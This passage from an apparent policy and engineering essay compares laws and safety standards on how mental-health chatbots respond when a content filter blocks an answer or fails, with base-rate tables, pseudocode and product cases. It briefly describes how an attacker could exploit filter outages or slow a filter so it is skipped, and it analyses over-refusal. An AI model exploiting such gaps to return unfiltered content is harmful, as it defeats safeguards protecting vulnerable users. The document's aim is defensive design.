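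The Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) and four other government bodies issued the final rules in April, with effect from 15 July. The rules set two levels of response. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must promptly generate content that calms them and encourages them to seek help. If a user's life or health is clearly in danger, for example during self-harm or a suicide attempt, the provider must intervene with suitable help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Users must supply these contact details when they register. The rules do not require a person to take over.

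Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's English summary, describes the second level as covering an intent to commit suicide or self-harm. On that reading, far more messages would lead to a call to a relative than if the level applied only to people acting on their thoughts. "I keep thinking about hurting myself" expresses neither an act nor a clear intention, so the user would probably get the calming content.

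Unlike OpenAI's trusted contact feature, China's rules make contact compulsory once the danger is clear. Providers must protect users' privacy when they make contact, but the rules don't require a person to review the case first. Compulsory contact could save someone who is unable to ask for help, but it could also discourage teenagers from confiding in the app, as OpenAI's parental alerts might.

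The rules cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service and question-answering tools, so they may not protect a student who mentions suicide to a homework assistant. Providers that break the rules and harm someone's life or health face fines of up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000.

### Laws against AI therapy

Other American states regulate chatbots that act as therapists. Moen (2026) counts six such states in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide published by an app maker. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight, including Delaware and Maine.

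Illinois forbids offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada bars AI providers from offering a system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human.

These laws may affect what people see after a block. A generated answer that guides someone through coping exercises could look like therapy, but a message with a helpline number couldn't, so a company worried about the Illinois law has a reason to replace the model's answer with a template, even if the answer would have been more useful.

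The two kinds of law can also conflict over detection. According to Moen, Illinois doesn't let clinicians use AI to "detect emotions or mental states", while the laws on companions require software to detect suicidal thoughts. Few products will fall under both, because the Illinois rule concerns licensed professionals and the companion laws concern operators. But a clinic that offers its patients a chatbot between appointments should get legal advice before turning on a distress classifier.

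### The four outcomes compared

The table covers cases where a user has written about self-harm and the system has recognised this. The Samaritans guidelines and the British clinical advice apply by analogy.

| Source | Blank output | Generic refusal | Templated safe completion | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association | Falls short, because it gives no route to help | Falls short for the same reason | Fits, if it has clear contact details and clickable links | Wants tested routes to human support, but doesn't require a person to join the chat |
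| Samaritans (2020) | Conflicts with the advice to explain and offer support | Conflicts with the same advice | Fits, if it is short and kind and lists 24-hour services | Suggests trained staff or volunteers as an option |
| NICE and Mughal and colleagues | Ends contact before anyone has assessed the person | Ends contact, and may seem disrespectful | Can't replace an individual assessment | Closest fit, if the person who takes over can assess needs and follow up |
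| California Legislature and New York State Legislature | Not enough without a separate crisis notification | Not enough without a separate crisis notification | Enough, if it refers the user to crisis services | Not required, and the notification must still appear |
| Hawaii State Legislature | Not enough, because the operator must try to refer the user | Not enough for the same reason | Enough, if it refers the user to crisis services | Not required, and the AI must not pass itself off as the human helper |
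| Cyberspace Administration of China | Not enough | Not enough | Fits extreme distress, but not a clear danger to life | Must contact a guardian or emergency contact if life is in danger |

A template does best mainly because it is the easiest outcome to specify and check. A regulator can check a message for a hotline number far more easily than judge the quality of a conversation. Even "If you are in crisis, call 988" alone would satisfy the referral duties in all three American states.

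An app can make the two least useful outcomes lawful with little effort. If it shows a crisis card next to a blank answer, the card may count as the notification that New York and California require. Under Samaritans' advice, the app should still explain why the answer is missing.

### Referring early and staying with the person

The American laws require a referral as soon as someone expresses suicidal thoughts, while clinicians want to find out more and stay in contact. Developers can do both, because none of the three laws in force requires the app to end the conversation after the referral. The app can show the helpline buttons at once and let the model continue the conversation.

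It is harder to decide whether the model should continue the conversation. The American Psychological Association doubts that chatbots can manage a crisis reliably, and Samaritans warns that their safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. Both concerns are reasons to keep the exchange short. But showing a crisis line number again doesn't help someone who has already called one without success.

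Oregon's law, which takes effect in 2027, comes closest to covering this situation. Tobey and colleagues report that if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the AI must provide "additional intervention", and the provider must use clinical best practices to decide what form it takes. Colorado and Georgia will also require procedures for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. These laws cover cases where a first referral fails, but they let the company choose what to do next.

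Advice about memory also conflicts. The American Psychological Association recommends limiting chatbot memory so that users don't imagine a continuous relationship with the chatbot. But without a record of yesterday's conversation, an app can't follow up on it or take into account that the person has already tried the helpline. A sensible compromise would be to store only a brief safety record, such as the date of the last referral and whether the person used it, and to delete it after a few weeks.

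Samaritans recommends a personal style, including the user's name where appropriate, while the psychologists want chatbots to seem less human. The New York State Legislature's *Notifications* (2026) requires companions to tell users that they are not talking to a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. Hawaii requires operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from seeming human when someone seeks help for self-harm or suicide. A message can follow all of this by using the person's name and stating that it is automatic.

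China's rules require a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbid it from using further conversation to hold them back. This is meant to prevent companion apps from pressuring users to stay, but it creates a problem that the American rules don't. If someone writes about suicide and then types "goodbye", a counsellor would want to ask whether they were safe, and an app that asked might break the rule. Leaving the helpline details on the screen after the chat closes would avoid most of this problem.

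New child safety laws may cause more chatbot conversations to end early. In September 2026, California's governor signed bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In October, New York banned certain chatbot behaviour towards children (ABC News, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). From 2027, Connecticut will forbid companies from offering minors an AI companion that could foreseeably provide mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

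A company may respond to such rules by blocking every mention of mental health in teenagers' accounts. A 14-year-old who writes about self-harm would then be the user most likely to get a refusal. Samaritans' advice on paused accounts would help here too. If the app has to stop the conversation, it should explain why and tell the teenager where to find someone to talk to that night.

Rules on chatbots are changing quickly. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). A company that operates nationally may find it simplest to follow the strictest crisis rule everywhere. That rule could be California's ban on responses "about" suicidal thoughts, if read literally, and people would then get a hotline number and no conversation.

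## Choosing between fail-closed and fail-safe design

Laws on AI companions require a referral when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, but they let developers decide what an app does when its filter gives an uncertain result or has stopped working. Engineers have long faced the same choice with doors, machines and computer accounts, and they use three terms for the options.

A fail-closed system lets no text through when it breaks or its filter gives an uncertain result, and a fail-open system lets all text through when its filter breaks. A fail-safe system moves to the state in which people are least likely to come to harm, so the same product may have to block text in one situation and let it through in another.

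### Door locks in a fire

Electric door locks show the difference. The US National Institutes of Health bulletin *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) explains that a "fail safe" lock opens when the power goes off and a "fail secure" lock stays shut. If a fire cuts the power, a fail-secure lock protects the property inside from thieves, while a fail-safe lock lets people through.

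NIH recommends fail-secure locks for most doors. "Secure" refers only to the outside of the door, the side with the key. According to The Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, most doors let people out with either type of lock. Magnetic locks are an exception because they have no latch that a person can turn from inside, so building codes require them to release when the power fails.

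On a fire door, the electric part that holds the latch must be fail-secure, since a door that came open in a power cut could let the fire spread. Here the lock that stays shut protects people too, so which lock is safer depends on what is on each side of the door.

NIH's biocontainment laboratories need both fail-closed and fail-safe protection. During a power cut, their doors stay locked from the outside so intruders can't reach the pathogens, but they must still meet the rules on exits so scientists can get out. When a filter blocks an answer, a developer can similarly withhold the dangerous text while giving the user a way to reach help, which a blank screen doesn't do.

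### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

Security engineers often use "fail-safe" for a system that stays shut. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles, meaning that a computer should deny access unless a rule specifically permits it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, instead defines "fail safe" as a way of shutting down that prevents damage to data, property and life but "still might cause a security compromise".

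A security engineer and a psychologist could therefore agree that an app should be fail-safe while having opposite designs in mind. They can avoid this by writing down what the user will see.

The two meanings don't always conflict. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a review of lists of such principles, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave.

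Saltzer and Schroeder preferred denial because someone soon complains when a system wrongly refuses access, but nobody may notice when it wrongly grants access. This reasoning works well for an office computer, where an employee who can't open a file calls the IT department. It works less well for a chatbot whose users don't know that a filter exists and whose developer's statistics may count a blocked answer as a success, because a wrong refusal can then go unnoticed for as long as a wrong permission.

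A content filter looks for forbidden text and lets the rest through, which is the kind of design Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. Making the filter fail-closed helps when it crashes, but not when it is working and misses something.

### Withholding text and abandoning the user

Developers have to decide whether to show flagged text and whether to give the user help or an explanation, and any combination is possible.

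| | With help or an explanation | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Text withheld** | A prewritten message with helpline buttons | A blank screen |
| **Text shown** | An answer with a crisis card beside it | An ordinary answer, with no sign that anything was flagged |

Ni and Yang make a similar distinction in clinical work. They argue that a clinician who restricts a patient during a crisis has not abandoned them, because the clinician acts to keep the patient safe and maintains the relationship. For example, a nurse might take away a patient's tablets and then sit with them.

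Offering help alongside dangerous text doesn't make the text harmless. If the Raine family's allegations are true, ChatGPT gave information about suicide methods, and the crisis referrals that OpenAI counts did not undo the harm.

Adding messages and buttons creates more parts that can fail. A helpline directory covering 50 countries, for example, goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's first principle, which is to keep a protection mechanism as small and simple as possible. But a short stored message with one local number adds very little complexity, and it still works if the directory fails.

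### What product safety guidance implies

Product safety guidance addresses harm to people, so it is more useful here than principles for protecting files. However, the main standards predate today's chatbots, so applying them to a blocked answer requires inference.

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery safe. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) defines a safe state as the state of the equipment "when safety is achieved". It defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. By these definitions, a developer has to consider what happens to the person looking at an empty text box before calling it a safe state.

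IEC notes that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the equipment. An aircraft in flight, unlike a power saw, can't be made safe by switching it off. A conversation with a suicidal person is more like the aircraft, because ending it doesn't end the danger. IEC also allows for intermediate safe states before the final one. An app could show the helpline buttons first, then ask whether the person has reached someone, and keep the buttons on the screen until they have.

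ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, ranks the ways of reducing a risk:

1. Design the product so that the hazard is absent or small.
2. Add guards and protective devices.
3. Give users information, such as warnings.

Safe design comes first because it is likely to keep working, whereas even good guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. In a chatbot, the closest equivalent to safe design is training the main model to answer well. The classifier is a guard, and a helpline message is a form of instruction. A company has the order wrong if it relies on a strict filter to make up for a badly trained model, or if it treats showing a hotline number as a complete solution.

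ISO/IEC also warns that a measure chosen to reduce one risk should not create another intolerable one. This warning is the strongest support in these standards for explaining a block. A filter that stops an answer about suicide methods reduces one risk, but if it leaves the screen blank, someone in danger may not know where to get help. The guide includes "the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm" in a risk's probability, and a helpline number gives the person one such possibility.

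Under the guide, designers should plan for predictable misuse and for vulnerable consumers, including people at greater risk because of their age or mental condition. Some users of a wellbeing app will predictably write about self-harm, so companies can't avoid planning for it by stating in their terms that the app is not for emergencies.

Medical devices have their own standard, ISO 14971, with the same three steps. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a summary from the British standards body BSI, explains that manufacturers must check whether their safety measures work and whether they introduce new risks. If the remaining risk is too high, the manufacturer can weigh it against the device's benefits, change the design or restrict who uses it. Otherwise it has to abandon the product. A company that followed this process for a therapy chatbot would presumably have to list "the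 filter blocks a patient in crisis" as a risk and test what the patient sees.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has begun to consider such chatbots. On 6 November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot to treat adults with major depression. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

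According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted each patient to agree on a plan with their clinician in case symptoms got worse. It suggested that developers consider a "single tap" button for reaching more support, including emergency services where appropriate. The button would still be available after a block if the developer kept it separate from the chat. The committee also wanted crisis information on the product's label.

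FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that an FDA official, Pamela Scott, recommended applying ISO 14971 throughout a device's life and named missed crises as a possible hazard. For a chatbot that would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician, the committee wanted a way to stop use or escalate care when danger or uncertainty was high. A blank screen stops use, but the patient still needs care, so the sensible reading is that a device should usually both stop use and escalate care.

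The committee's advice is nonbinding and covers medical devices, not general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee asked that trials count adverse events and false negatives (crises the device misses), but neither summary mentions false positives. If regulators judge a developer mainly on missed crises, the developer has a reason to set the filter's threshold very low. How much harm that does depends on what the app shows people it blocks by mistake.

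### A million conversations

Suppose the wellbeing app handles a million conversations and 0.15% of them involve someone at risk of suicide. The classifier detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are illustrative. The 0.15% comes from an OpenAI estimate, cited by Ni and Yang, of the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who express suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI counted users, not conversations, and an app for people in distress would probably have a higher share.

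| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not blocked | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| All conversations | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the blocked conversations involve someone at risk, because harmless conversations are so common that the 1% the filter wrongly blocks make up most of the total. If that false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, the at-risk share of blocked conversations would rise to 57%.

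Whatever appears after a block therefore has to work for both groups.

| What appears | 1,350 people at risk | 9,985 others |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | No answer and no route to help | No answer, and they will probably blame the app |
| Generic refusal | No route to help, and they may feel rejected | No answer, and an implied accusation |
| Prewritten message in place of the answer | A route to help | No answer, and a message they don't need |
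| Careful generated answer with a crisis card | A reply and a route to help, with some risk that the reply is harmful | Most of what they asked for, and a card they can ignore |
| Handover to a counsellor | A human being, if one is free | A wait for someone they don't need |

Unlike a blank screen, the prewritten message gives people a number to call. In the Koko trial, at least 16% of the people who saw only a list of crisis services later reported using one. At that rate, roughly 217 of the 1,350 would contact a service, though fewer might do so after a block.

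Handing users over to a counsellor is the hardest option to provide. At half an hour each, 11,335 conversations would take about 5,700 hours of counsellors' time, nearly 90% of it with people who aren't at risk.

Even a correct block may withhold a good answer if the filter checks only what the user wrote. Suppose the model would have given harmful answers to 5% of the 1,350 people and acceptable answers to everyone else. The filter would then prevent about 68 harmful answers and withhold about 11,267 acceptable ones, or 166 for every harmful answer it stops.

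The company still has reason to keep the filter on, since one of those 68 answers could help someone to die. But checking the model's answer as well as the user's message could let many of the acceptable answers through. The replacement message matters a great deal for people whose answers stay blocked, because most of them have lost something useful.

The replacement also affects where the developer should set the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raises detection from 90% to 95% and false positives from 1% to 3%. The filter then flags 75 more people who are at risk and 19,970 more who aren't. If each flag produces a blank screen, the added false positives are a serious drawback. If each flag adds a crisis card beside a checked answer, most of those 19,970 people lose very little, so the developer can more easily justify the lower threshold to find more people in danger.

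People stop noticing warnings that appear too often. Brooke Trainum, a speaker at the FDA meeting, said that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts about their patients. Users might well ignore frequent crisis cards too.

### When the filter stops working

Now suppose the filter breaks down and gives no verdict for 0.1% of the million conversations. If the app handles that many a month, this is an outage of about 43 minutes. It affects 1,000 conversations, and on average one or two of these involve someone at risk.

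| During the outage | Effect on about 998 people who aren't at risk | Effect on one or two people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed, with a blank screen | They get no answer | They get no answer and no route to help |
| Fail-open | They get ordinary answers | They get answers that no filter has checked |
| Fail-safe, with a stored message and helpline numbers | They can't chat, but they know why | They have a route to help, but no conversation |

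When Azure fails open, it returns the unfiltered answer with status 200 and an ordinary finish reason. The error appears in a field called content_filter_results, which contains the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error, but an app that simply displays the text will run normally without the check.

The figures above somewhat support Microsoft's choice. During the outage, the main model still has its own safety training. If it gives harmful answers to 5% of people at risk, the app would produce one harmful answer in about 13 outages of this size, whereas failing closed would cut off 1,000 people each time. Microsoft also sells the same service to hospitals, shops and engineering firms, and it can't know which mistake would be worse for each of them. The service returns both the text and the error, so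 developers can decide for themselves.

The argument against leaving the decision to developers is that many won't make one, because they don't know about the error. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a system that fails by granting access may go on doing so unnoticed. A company could promise parents that it filters every answer, then show unfiltered answers for hours without knowing.

The calculation also assumes that outages happen at random, but someone who wants forbidden content can send the same request thousands of times until one arrives while the filter is down. Azure also skips the filter when it is too slow, so an attacker who found a way to slow it down could get unfiltered answers. In a fail-closed system, the same attacker could instead shut down the service for everyone. Saltzer and Schroeder also count this as a security violation, which they call "denial of use".

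Fail-open with an error code is therefore a defensible choice for a provider but a poor one for an app that serves people in distress. The app's developer can change it with a few lines of code:

```
reply = ask_model(message)
if reply has a filter error:
    alert_developer()
    if backup_check(message, reply.text) finds no problem:
        show(reply.text)
    else:
        show(stored_help_message)
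```

The backup check could be another company's classifier or a small one on the app's own servers, but it should not depend on the service that has just failed. This code works only if the app waits for the whole answer before showing any of it. If the backup check also fails, the app should show the stored message.

The message has to suit every user, because the app can't tell who is at risk without a filter. It could read, "We can't check answers right now, so the chat is paused. If you need to talk to someone, these services are open," followed by the buttons. Someone who wanted a recipe will find the second sentence odd but harmless.

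People can also act as a backup. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, an experimental therapy chatbot, told the FDA committee that a classifier looked for signs of crisis and triggered options for getting more help. During the trial, his team also read all the messages in near real time, so someone would still have been watching if the classifier had failed. A small clinical service could do this, but no company could do it for a million conversations.

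Developers should rehearse a filter outage. They can switch off the filter in a test version of the app, send the app messages about self-harm and check what appears on the screen. MIT researchers Dr. Celi and Mr. Hilel urged the FDA to require companies to let independent researchers simulate crises on their systems. Those tests would be more informative if they included a broken filter.

### Four products

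The safest response depends on who is using the product, what they lose if the text doesn't appear, and who gets hurt if it does. The table applies this to four cases. The recommendations are inferences from the evidence and standards above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Product | After a block | During a filter outage |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis chat | Withhold the flagged text, show helpline buttons and keep the conversation open | Offer fixed exercises and stored helpline numbers |
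| Clinician's notes | Keep the text and mark it for the clinician to check | Keep transcribing |
| Vaccine phone line | Play an approved answer and offer a person | Play approved answers only |
| Request for help making a weapon | Withhold the help, tell the user why in general terms and offer an appeal | Withhold answers from the most capable model |

In a crisis chat, an unfiltered answer might describe a suicide method, but a blank screen might be the last thing someone sees before attempting suicide. The app should therefore withhold the dangerous text and keep responding to the person. If the filter goes down, the app could switch to prewritten exercises until the filter works again, since Woebot's users were about as satisfied with its fixed version as with its generative one.

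In clinicians' notes, a filter has almost nobody to protect, because the user is a professional and the transcript only repeats what somebody said in the room. Müller wrote that his product served licensed clinicians who had logged in and had their patients' consent. A missing line about suicidal thoughts could mislead the next doctor, so fail-open is the fail-safe choice. If the provider's filter removes text anyway, the note should mark the gap with something like "[text missing: check the recording]", so that no one mistakes it for a complete record.

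An app that writes its own summary or suggests a diagnosis needs more caution than one that transcribes, because it can introduce errors that weren't in the conversation. The app should still show the clinician the flagged passage, but keep it out of the record until the clinician approves it.

**Vaccine phone line.** A language model that invents a side effect could put a caller off a vaccine, so there is good reason to check its answers. But callers who ask whether vaccines cause autism need a reply, and silence may strengthen the rumour. Most callers ask similar questions, so a public-health team can write, approve and record answers to the 50 most common ones in advance. The line then follows Saltzer and Schroeder's preferred design, in which the system allows only what someone has approved. This fail-closed system can play a recording when the model's answer is blocked, instead of leaving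 the caller in silence. The recordings won't cover every question, so callers should also be able to reach a nurse or leave a number.

When a user asks for help making a weapon, withholding the content may be entirely right. The answer would endanger other people, who can't protect themselves by ignoring it, and a single successful attack could kill many of them. Most people lose little if a chatbot won't explain how to build a bomb. This balance is the reverse of the clinician's case, and it justifies blocking even when the filter is unsure or broken.

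Failing closed doesn't justify a blank screen. Some of the people blocked will be students, novelists or chemists, and a sentence such as "This app doesn't give instructions for making weapons" tells them what happened without helping an attacker. Legitimate researchers also need a way to appeal. If someone has also written that they want to hurt a particular person, or themselves, the app should still block the dangerous material but show them how to get help.

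The choice is harder for general chatbots because they handle all four kinds of request. When the filter is working, its categories can guide the response. During an outage, the chatbot can't distinguish requests for weapons from requests for recipes, so the same rule has to apply to every request. Failing open could give an attacker unfiltered access to the most capable model, while failing closed cuts off millions of harmless conversations.

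A fallback model is a compromise between the two. During the outage, the company could send every request to a model too weak to be much help with a weapon, and tell users it has done so. That model would handle recipes and homework well enough. It might be worse at helping someone in distress, so the app should keep a help button on the screen that works without the filter or either model.
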